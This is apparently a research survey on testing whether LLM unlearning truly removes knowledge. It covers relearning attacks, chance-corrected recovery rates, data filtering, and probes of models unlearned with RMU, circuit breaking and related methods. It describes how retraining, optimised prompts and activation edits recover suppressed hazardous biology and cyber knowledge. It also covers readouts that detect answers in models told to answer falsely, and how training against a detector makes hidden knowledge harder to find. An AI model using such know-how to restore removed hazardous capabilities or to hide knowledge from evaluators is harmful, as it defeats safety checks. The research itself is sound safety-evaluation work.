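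For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, yet accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

For the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answer were below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning teaches facts through fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

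This result comes from only one dataset, and it has already changed once. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the forgotten information. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates, and when Deeb and Roger replaced them, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. They don't explain why a few repeated names had such a large effect.

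#### The control and the stress test

To check that T contained no information about V, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the excess may be luck, because the standard error is about 2.4 points with 314 test questions across two runs, and 31.2% was the highest score they could get.

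The other three datasets have no such control, since every available version of Llama had already read about those subjects. A model that knew nothing about Pac-Man's release might still guess that an arcade game came out around 1980. Retraining on multiple-choice questions can also teach guessing habits, such as picking the longest option, which Sondej and Yang suspected in their cybersecurity results. Both effects can raise the scores of both the unlearned and original models, which pushes the ratio toward 100%. The 88% figure therefore probably overstates how much specific knowledge survived, though such guesses are unlikely to account for most of it.

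Deeb and Roger separately stress-tested whether the method could detect facts that were certainly still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. They included other invented birthdays in the retain set to push the model to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general.

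Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but stayed at 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. So the test can recover fine-tuned birthdays hidden by at least one fairly selective block, which makes its failure to recover them in the main birthday experiment stronger evidence of real loss. But gradient difference could change every layer in that experiment, and it may have hidden the facts in a way that the stress test didn't cover.

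### Subtracting chance

The recovery rate doesn't allow for guessing. If the original model scores 80%, a model that recovered nothing would still score about 25% on four-option questions, which gives a recovery rate of $25/80$, or 31%. Writing $a_u$ and $a_o$ for the two accuracies, a ratio that starts from zero is

$$R_c = \frac{a_u - 0.25}{a_o - 0.25}.$$

With an original score of 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 70.4% and a corrected rate of 83%. A recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of 28% and a corrected rate of only about 5%. The correction barely changes the main finding, but it makes the birthday result much starker. The model that had never seen the birthdays would have a recovery rate of $31.2/80$, or 39%. Gradient difference and random incorrect answer may have left nothing that this retraining could recover.

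Later papers measure recovery in other ways. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts accuracy after unlearning from accuracy after retraining. This cancels out the score expected from guessing, but it can make a method that never worked look successful. A model that scores 60% after unlearning and 62% after retraining has a gap of only 2 points, although it has kept most of its knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains on 10% or 30% of the forget set and reports the highest score on the rest of the set at any point during retraining.

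Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B with newer methods. Their strongest combination has three parts. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers toward right angles with their original values. CIR, Sondej and Yang's technique, filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates. Xiao and colleagues' own addition, minor component unlearning (MCU), does something similar to the activations before calculating the loss. The last two columns below are recalculated from their accuracies, with the original model's score before any retraining as the denominator:

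| Test and method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Simple ratio | Chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 95% | 91% |
| Cybersecurity, combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 55% | 20% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 78% | 64% |
| Biology, combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 41% | 4% |
| Years, RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 94% | 91% |
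| Years, combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 45% | 14% |

After correcting for chance, between 4% and 20% of the model's knowledge is recoverable after the combination is applied. The simple ratio, which doesn't correct for chance, makes it seem that about half is recoverable. The combination did little damage elsewhere, lowering the MMLU score by less than 2 points. The claim that retraining recovers at least 88% is therefore a finding about three methods in 2024 and no longer holds for the best methods.

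### Why some changes are easy to reverse

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with principal components, which are directions in the activations ranked by how much the activations vary along them. In Llama, a few dominant components account for most of the variation on forget-set text, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

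Their theory gives the share of the change along component $k$ that $t$ steps of retraining reverse as

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along another with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, and it largely assumes that retraining pulls the activations back toward their original values.

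An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the emphasis on dominant components. They started with MLP Breaking and CIR, then kept the unlearning loss away from 32 directions. After retraining, accuracy on cybersecurity was 31.6% when these were the dominant directions, 36.9% when they were middle-ranked, and 37.6% when they were chosen at random.

The results for biology are less stable. Excluding 8 dominant directions lowered accuracy after retraining from 29.7% to 26.4%, but excluding only 2 raised it to 36.7%. MCU also helped much less without CIR, reducing RMU's cybersecurity score after retraining by less than a point.

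### Recovery in older networks

Researchers had noticed that reteaching some forgotten facts can bring back others decades before anyone tried to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge. Hinton and Sejnowski reported this in 1986 in an early kind of neural network. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 random pairs of binary patterns, then disturbed its memory by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on only 10 of the original pairs, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as those 10.

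They compare this to a camera knocked out of focus. A single blurred photograph of a familiar scene is enough to estimate the blur, and the same correction then sharpens photographs of other scenes. Similarly, when one disturbance has affected many memories, relearning a few of them partly cancels the disturbance for all of them.

The geometry is easiest to see in a network with two weights, because the weights can be plotted as a point on a plane. In a linear network, the pairs of weights that give the right answer to a question form a straight line. A second question has its own line, and the original weights lie where the two lines cross. Random damage moves the weights to some point on a circle around the crossing. Retraining on one question moves them straight toward its line, and from most points on the circle this also brings them closer to the other line.

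The size of the effect depends on how similar the two questions are. Let $v$ be the random change to the weights, and let the questions have inputs $x$ and $x'$ of length 1 with cosine $c$. The squared error on the first question is $(v \cdot x)^2$. Relearning the second removes the part of $v$ that lies along $x'$, so the error on the first becomes

$$\left(v \cdot (x - c\,x')\right)^2.$$

The vector $x - c\,x'$ has squared length $1 - c^2$. Averaged over all directions of damage, the error on the untrained question therefore falls by a fraction $c^2$, which is 64% at a cosine of 0.8 and zero if the inputs are at right angles. The same $c^2$ gave the loss on neighbouring facts in the toy memory, so the overlap between inputs spreads both damage and repair.

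Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, analyze linear networks with random inputs and at least as many weights as facts. They prove that relearning $n_2$ facts in a network with $n$ weights removes, on average, $n_2/n$ of the error on the remaining facts. In simulations with 100 weights, relearning 50 facts removed about half of the error on another 50. The chance of some improvement on the remaining facts is 68% with two weights and approaches 100% as the network grows.

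This differs from generalisation, in which the retaught facts contain clues to the others. Stone and Jupp chose every answer at random, so the retaught facts contained no such clues. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) reports recovery without generalisation in networks with hidden units, and more recovery when the weights move further back toward their old values.

Even training on an unrelated task can slightly improve a network's performance on a forgotten one. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, damaged a network's memory of one task and then trained it on a new one. After random damage, the first round of new training improved performance on the old task in 248 of 380 runs. When the damage came from learning a different task, the number was 241, but it fell below half of the runs after the fifth round.

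Their explanation is that the damaged weights lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere around the original weights, and a move toward almost any distant point starts by cutting through the sphere. But if the new task's solution is five times as far from the original weights as the damaged weights are, a straight path toward it typically gets only about 2% closer to the original weights. That is far too little to explain a result cited in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), in which training on retain-set material alone raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%.

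### Recovery doesn't require a block

The older networks had no mechanism for withholding answers, yet after only random damage they recovered facts that weren't retaught. So when V returns in Deeb and Roger's test, the information must have survived, but the recovery rate alone can't distinguish between suppression (a block on the information), obfuscation (noise covering it) and representation disruption (damage to shared features).

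Stone and Jupp's formula predicts that, after random damage to a model with 8 billion weights, retraining on 628 facts would restore less than a ten-millionth of the loss. This does not rule out random damage as an explanation for recovery in large models, because the formula assumes that inputs point in random directions, whereas the activations of language models share a few dominant ones. If 90% of the squared length of every input lies in the same ten directions, random damage does most of its harm through those ten, and retraining on a few hundred facts is enough to repair most of it.

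Experiments on fine-tuned models also suggest that a few directions can account for much of the damage. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, OLMo's recall of old facts collapsed later in fine-tuning. Removing the strongest direction from each matrix's weight change kept recall close to its original level, while removing a random direction made no difference. Removing the strongest direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so it erased some of the new learning.

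*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a clear case of general repair in an unlearned model. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr-7B's general accuracy to 26%. Retraining raised it to 55%, and accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 17 points. The retraining had at least partly repaired the model's ability to answer questions of any kind. An evaluator who measured only the forgotten facts could easily have concluded that retraining had lifted a block on them. Testing the model on unrelated topics before and after retraining helps to distinguish the two explanations, because lifting a selective block should leave those scores roughly unchanged.

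Researchers can also watch recovery happen in networks small enough to interpret. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each of which is true when all of its variables are true. They erased one clause and retrained the network on the others. In the main experiment, no two clauses shared a variable, so the others contained no information about the erased one.

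The network came to recognise at least 80% of the erased clause's examples in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and in 83% after the task vector method. This happened because both methods had left the clause's pattern in the weights almost intact, with a cosine distance from the original of less than 0.02. But networks trained from the start to imitate the original network on the other clauses alone had a cosine distance of about 1, and none of them recovered the clause.

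Kodama and colleagues also found that retraining moved the weights almost exactly along the line of the original erasure, and concluded that retraining reverses the erasure instead of changing the weights at random. The alignment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the variables in a clause are interchangeable. Erasure and retraining may both shift all of their weights by similar amounts, which would put the two changes on the same line anyway.

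### When the facts don't return

A failure to recover V has several explanations besides removal. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts that are hidden separately in the model, for instance in different layers. In that case, undoing the block on one person's birthday would not restore access to anyone else's.

Whether forgotten facts return also depends on the type of damage. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) repeated their analysis for weights that shrink toward zero instead of drifting at random, and found that relearning some facts made the others worse. Halving every weight destroys no information, but in their simulated setting, with 100 weights and 100 facts, relearning 50 facts would then raise the average squared error on the other 50 from about 0.25 to 0.5. The relearned facts return to full strength and interfere with the others, which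 are still too weak to cancel the effect. An evaluator who relied on retraining would wrongly conclude that the other facts had been erased.

Xiao and colleagues' low scores are ambiguous for a related reason. Their method moves the changes into directions where retraining reverses them slowly, and their formula implies that longer retraining would reverse more of them. They also argue that minor components differ so much between examples that retraining on related data could never reliably restore them. Even if they are right, this limits only what retraining can recover, and another method might still find the original answers in the weights.

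A badly damaged model may also be unable to produce facts it still stores. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their general abilities did not regain them after retraining, and their accuracy on the forgotten material rose by at most 1.2 points. Low recovery in such a model is poor evidence that any particular fact was erased.

Some networks respond badly to the retraining. Kodama and colleagues' imitation networks did lack the erased clause, but they also failed to reach 80% when the retraining data included that clause among all the others, and learned it only when trained on it alone. A failure on V is therefore more informative if the evaluator first shows that the same retraining works on T and can recover facts deliberately hidden in a copy of the model.

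## What the speed and extent of relearning depend on

Many researchers retrain a model on the forgotten subject itself and report how quickly its score rises. A fast rise suggests that the knowledge was suppressed, and a slow one that it was removed. Deeb and Roger objected that the speed has no reliable baseline, but a model that never had the knowledge can provide one.

### Models that never read the material

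Developers can create such a model by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They also used circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) to suppress biothreat knowledge after training. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text from WMDP's biology forget set.

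The filtered models resisted this retraining for more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. Even retraining on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Most of the knowledge that returned must therefore have already been in the circuit-broken models' weights.

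The filtered models, which lacked the tested knowledge, scored higher on multiple-choice questions than the circuit-broken models, even after O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A model whose knowledge is suppressed can therefore score lower than one that lacks it, and an evaluator who ranked the two by score would wrongly conclude that the suppressed model had less knowledge.

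In two other comparisons, filtered models also relearned more slowly than RMU models. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an RMU model needed 50 steps (13 million tokens of forget-set text) to match the loss of an unfiltered model, while a strictly filtered model needed 350 steps (92 million tokens). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, at 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the target documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as an RMU model, and one trained without the individual target tokens needed 13 times as many. How slowly a filtered model relearns therefore depends heavily on how thorough the filter was.

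The RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models' loss fell more gradually. One would expect a steep early drop if retraining first undoes a block and only then has to teach the model anything.

General damage can also slow relearning, because a weaker model may learn more slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* controls for this when testing SGTM, a method that confines the target knowledge to certain weights during training so that developers can delete them. The SGTM model took 350 steps to recover, as long as the strictly filtered model, but it was somewhat worse at general text. The paper therefore compared it with filtered models whose training had stopped early, at the same general loss. Late in retraining, the SGTM model's curve matched that of a weakly filtered model, so SGTM probably removed the knowledge less thoroughly than the 350 steps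 suggest.

### Suppressed models that relearn more slowly than ignorant ones

If removal always led to the slowest relearning, a filtered model would set the upper limit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show that it doesn't. They removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and pretrained models on the rest. In some models, they also interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed to reach the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

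| Training | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

RMU made an already filtered model about 50% slower to relearn, and gradient ascent made one 20 times slower. It seems more likely that ascent did this by leaving the model's internal features in a state that makes medicine harder to learn than by removing leftover knowledge. Some medical knowledge must have slipped through the filter, and ascent may have removed part of it. But even a model with no medical knowledge would have ordinary language skills to build on, so it's hard to see how losing the little that remained could multiply the training needed by 20. Glarou and Jaggi leave open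 whether the models differ in leftover knowledge or in how they organise what they know.

A worse starting point can't explain a delay this long either. Suppose retraining shrinks a model's excess loss exponentially, from $e_0$ to $e_0 e^{-kn}$ after $n$ tokens. The number of tokens needed to reach a threshold $e^*$ is then

$$n = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{e_0}{e^*}.$$

If the filtered model starts at twice the threshold, a second model with the same learning rate $k$ would have to start at about a million ($2^{20}$) times the threshold to take 20 times as long. A lower $k$ is a far more plausible explanation for the longer time. In the experiment, the suppressed model's loss fell more slowly throughout.

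Deeper initial damage does not always mean slower relearning. Glarou and Jaggi let pretraining and suppression share the running averages of past gradients that an optimiser uses to choose its steps. In a model with 224 million parameters, this raised the medical loss by 25.2, compared with 8.1 when the averages were separate. Yet the model with shared averages relearned sooner, needing 2.5 times as many tokens as a model trained with filtering alone, while the model with separate averages needed 3.4 times as many. Nearly all of the extra damage in models with shared averages disappeared within the first few steps.

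The threshold also matters. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, too little text to replace a fifth of a training corpus. The filtered model probably reached the threshold mostly by adjusting to the style of medical papers, since loss is measured on every word and not just the facts. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions, where the suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one at the end of a longer attack, but by then had no advantage over the token-filtered model.

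These details make step and token counts almost impossible to compare across papers. The filtered model in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed about 900 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's. Differences in learning rate also make comparisons harder. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports faster recovery when retraining changes only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) than when it changes the whole model, but the learning rate was 50 times higher for LoRA.

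Models that start from different scores are also hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues addressed this by saving a model after every pass of unlearning, retraining each saved version, and comparing versions that had forgotten equally well. Models unlearned with their full method still recovered less than those unlearned without its new component.

Slow relearning is even weaker evidence when the developer has trained for it, as with TAR. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes delaying relearning the goal.

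### Which data bring the knowledge back

Fine-tuning on harmless text can restore material a model has unlearned, but researchers disagree about which text works best. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested this with BLUR, a benchmark that includes retraining data at three levels of relevance. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the character, the middle level covers wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. None of the text is supposed to contain answers to the test questions.

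They scored recovery by how much of the original model's answer reappeared, in order, in the retrained model's answer. These are the results for three cases:

| Forgotten material and method | After unlearning | Close text | Middle level | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

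Relearning usually worked better with text closer to the unlearned topic, and Hu and colleagues conclude that relevance "can affect" recovery. But for famous people, text about car brands worked as well as text about films and celebrities. The overlap score also rises with fluency. The WMDP model's answers had become badly garbled, so any training that restored ordinary sentences would raise its score a little. BLUR has no retrained control for measuring the size of this effect.

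*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found a more serious problem, which is that BLUR gave some models more training steps than others. It trained for a fixed number of passes through each dataset, and the datasets were different sizes. When the reanalysis used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, filler worked about as well as text about the character.

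The paper proposes that similar syntax matters more than a shared topic. Its main experiment used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The model had to forget ten authors, and each test question included details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth, from which the model had to give the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost identically to the test questions.

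Training on questions about different authors revived the forgotten names much more effectively than training on other questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set brought names back within a few updates, while the second brought back none, even though it contained the names. None of the questions in the second set asked for them, however. A control model that had never seen the ten authors stayed at 0% with both sets, so the revived names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

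Another test helps explain why. The researchers gave the unlearned model the opening words of the answer, up to "is", and it supplied the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that introduces the name, so practising that phrase on other authors was enough to bring the name back. The test provides direct evidence of suppression without any retraining. When the researchers reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the same method worked 30% of the time after 25 steps and never after that.

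These results support the syntactic explanation for TOFU, whose questions and answers are unusually repetitive. But the two sets differ in more than syntax, because the more effective one also asks for the same type of fact. The block may apply to requests for a name, however they are worded.

The evidence beyond TOFU is weaker. In a Harry Potter experiment with only ten questions, similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds worked better than passages about Harry Potter, even though the passages contained some of the answers. But the passages also differed from the questions in format. In a WMDP experiment, researchers replaced the key facts in a passage about an enzyme called ACE with nonsense, such as "viaducts" for a type of tissue. Training on this text restored almost all of the forgotten information. That is good evidence that the knowledge had survived, but the text still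 named ACE, so it shared both syntax and topic with the original.

Neither topic nor syntax explains why filler text can revive an answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* measures syntactic similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, filler is about as similar to the Harry Potter questions (0.18) as the passages about him are (0.19). But "Lorem ipsum" has no English sentence structure, so scores this low probably reflect little more than a shared alphabet. General repair of a damaged model is a better explanation.

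Topic can still matter in some cases, and Hu and colleagues' cautious conclusion holds, but the ranking in their data doesn't show that topic is the main cause. Damage curves therefore require as much care with the distance between retraining data and forgotten facts as with the distance between test questions and the target. A curve of recovery against topical distance could look flat because the block depends on wording.

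### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sort unlearned models by how much they lose and how much retraining restores. Let $E(\theta, T)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on material $T$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the original, unlearned and relearned weights. The two quantities are

$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_u, T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_r, T).$$

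Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if it is small on the retain set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget set is close to zero, and irreversible if $\Delta_r$ remains large. These two distinctions give four regimes, and the ideal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

Most of the experiments used Yi-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Some runs handled a single request to forget something, and others handled up to 100 requests in a row. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set:

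| Regime | Unlearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | 1 request, gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 58.5% | 71.0% | about 77% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, low learning rate | 6.2% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, six times that learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
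| Apparently irreversible, non-catastrophic | 50 requests, gradient difference on selected weights | 55.9% | 37.8% | 46.9% |

The second row shows why damage scores need caution, because the model had lost almost everything and brief retraining restored it. In a similar run, methods that barely changed the weights did not help. Jailbreaks, reworded prompts, worked examples and compression to lower numerical precision all left accuracy at 0.03% or less, while relearning raised it to 78.2%. The failure of prompting to elicit an answer was therefore not evidence of removal in this case.

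The third model failed to learn the forget set even when retrained on it, and it could no longer handle ordinary text either. It was probably too badly damaged for this amount of retraining to repair.

The last row seems to come closest to the ideal, but its relearning test was much weaker. The first three models were retrained on the whole forget set, while the last was retrained only on half of the retain set and, in a similar run, on unrelated data. In the run on unrelated data, its forget-set score rose from 27.8% to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible" for this reason. In their main experiments, retraining on just a tenth of the forget set could reverse every targeted loss they found.

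Another of their experiments shows how much the budget matters. A model that had fallen to 0% after 100 requests relearned from different amounts of three kinds of text. The percentages in the first column are relative to the size of the forget set:

| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
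| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

This model recovered almost completely with all of the retain-set text, but would have looked irreversibly changed with only 30% of it. "Irreversible" in the last regime therefore means only that the knowledge didn't return with the chosen data and budget. The knowledge may have been removed, but the experiment can't show that.

Xu and colleagues also report that larger shifts in a model's average activations predict worse recovery. That doesn't explain the apparently irreversible models, whose activations moved by 11.8 and 26.0 units, less than the 31.7 units for the model that recovered from 0%. The difference in retraining data is a simpler explanation.

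"Reversible" is ambiguous because training on the forget set can teach the material again, and several relearned models scored higher than the original. Training on unrelated text avoids this problem, but some of the resulting recovery is probably general repair of the model. A model that had never seen these abstracts could still predict much of their wording, so it would score far above 0%. A control model retrained without the forget set would show how much of the rise to 65.7% required memory of that set.

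### Forecasting recovery

If the speed of recovery depends on what unlearning left behind, an evaluator might be able to predict that speed without retraining the model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* with a score called J-Access. They asked models about forgotten TOFU authors without naming them, and kept only the questions on which the model didn't produce the name. They then translated activations from the middle and later layers into words, using an estimate of how the remaining layers would transform those activations, and checked whether part of the author's name was among the top ten words.

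If $A$ is the share of questions on which part of the name appears, the score is

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{control}}}.$$

Suppose the name appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the retrained control and 45% in the unlearned model. The score is then $(45 - 10)/(60 - 10) = 0.7$. Across 398 published models, made with eight unlearning methods, the median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models showed more access than the control.

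Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They retrained the control in the same way and subtracted its gains, which makes this one of the better-controlled relearning experiments. J-Access had a rank correlation of +0.35 with the extent of recovery and −0.70 with the number of steps needed, so it predicted speed considerably better than extent.

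Differences in starting point may explain part of the correlation with speed. Song and colleagues counted steps until the average probability of the right answers reached half its original level, and a model that began closer to that level would reach it sooner. They adjusted the correlation with extent for how well each model had forgotten and how useful it remained, which barely changed it (+0.33). But among models that had passed the forgetting test, the correlation with extent was only +0.18. A forecast would be most useful for these models, since an evaluator already knows that the others have failed.

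J-Access did not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that later returned and one that didn't, the version of the score chosen in advance ranked the one that returned higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The best simple predictor, the probability of the answer before retraining, did so only 58.2% of the time.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a route that many facts share, and that relearning a few authors reopens it for the rest. That would explain why a measure of the whole model works better than a measure of each fact. It also fits the soft gate in the toy memory, where one change in the gate's strength affects every fact behind it. But the same pattern could arise from how strong the unlearning was overall, because a lightly altered model would tend to show more access and recover sooner.

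J-Access stops forecasting relearning when developers train against it. As Song and colleagues increased a penalty on J-Access during unlearning, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The penalty had made the names harder to detect with this particular readout.

### Higher scores without the knowledge

Recovery can also look larger than it is. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an experiment in which training on school mathematics raised WMDP scores for five of six unlearning methods. The higher scores don't prove that the knowledge had survived, even though school mathematics contains no hazardous biology, because only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine.

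Guessing alone could produce a share like that. Suppose a model answers every question on a four-option test at random before retraining. Retraining restores one answer in six, and the model still guesses the rest. Its score rises from 25% to 37.5%, but only 44% of the newly correct answers come from restored knowledge. The others are lucky guesses on questions it got wrong before. The net rise in the score is a better measure of recovery than the number of newly correct answers, as long as the model really is guessing at random.

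Retraining can also improve a model's guesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, which often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-biology tests. False documents can't teach the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the models got better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

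Repeating the mathematics experiment with an ignorant model could separate these effects. If a filtered model gained as many points from the same mathematics training as the unlearned ones did, the gains would reflect better test-taking. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained nothing from Wikipedia text, which suggests that unrelated training doesn't usually help a model that lacks the knowledge. But mathematics exercises might help more than Wikipedia text, because they give a model practice in answering questions.

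## Probing and restoring the internal representations

Retraining changes a model's weights, so when knowledge returns, it can be unclear whether the model still had it before retraining. Probes avoid this problem because they only read the activations that an unlearned model already produces. But a model computes its answer layer by layer from facts stored in its weights, so a probe can find the answer only if that computation takes place.

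### What a probe result means

Suppose a model's later layers store a fact and unlearning disrupts an earlier layer. The later layers then receive garbled input and never retrieve the fact. A probe doesn't find the fact at any layer, even though the weights that store it haven't changed.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied Zephyr-7B after RMU had cut its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. They translated the activations at each layer directly into scores for the four answer letters. At the best layer, the highest-scoring letter was correct 66.2% of the time for the original model but only 31.8% for the RMU model. Yet when they removed certain directions from the RMU model's activations as it ran, its accuracy rose to 64.7%. They hadn't changed the weights, so the model must still have contained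 the knowledge.

A negative probing result also depends on the prompt. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes found nothing useful in an RMU model. With an ELM model, the probes did poorly on the original questions but much better when irrelevant filler text came first. The filler also raised the model's own accuracy to 57.3%. A failed probe is therefore evidence only about the prompts, layers and type of probe tried.

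Positive results can mislead too. Dingeto describes a probe that identified the right answer 98.5% of the time on two-option questions that a model was answering falsely. The right answer was always the option the model didn't give, so the probe could succeed by detecting the model's output and reversing it. When Dingeto fitted the probe to honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, its accuracy fell to chance.

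Probes can also learn patterns from their own training examples, such as that the longest option is often correct. Running the same probe on a retrained control would show how much of its accuracy comes from such patterns. Even when the information is in the activations, the model may not use it. Changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes would test this.

### Newer readouts

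Dingeto's readout borrows from the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The model sees a question with its answer options, and the readout takes the activations $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, it calculates the average difference between the right option $c$ and the wrong ones:

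$$w = \mathbb{E}_q\left[x_{q,c} - \operatorname{mean}_{j \neq c}\, x_{q,j}\right].$$

For a new question, the option whose activations have the largest dot product with $w$ counts as the one the model recognises.

Dingeto told eight models to answer falsely, and the readout still picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it did so only 28% to 40% of the time. It also worked on a password-locked model (93%) and a circuit-broken one (90%). After RMU or NPO, it mostly fell close to the level for unknown questions:

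| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 85% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 85% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 91% | 46% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 91% | 51% |

The models seem to use the direction that the readout measures. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But Dingeto couldn't establish that the model needs this direction.

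RMU conceals knowledge even by Dingeto's own prompt-based standard, since Łucki and colleagues raised Zephyr's score to 53.9% just by placing specially optimised text before the questions. So for RMU, Dingeto is wrong to treat a drop to the level for unknown questions as evidence that the knowledge is gone. The readout distinguishes a model that computes the answer but doesn't give it from one that never computes it.

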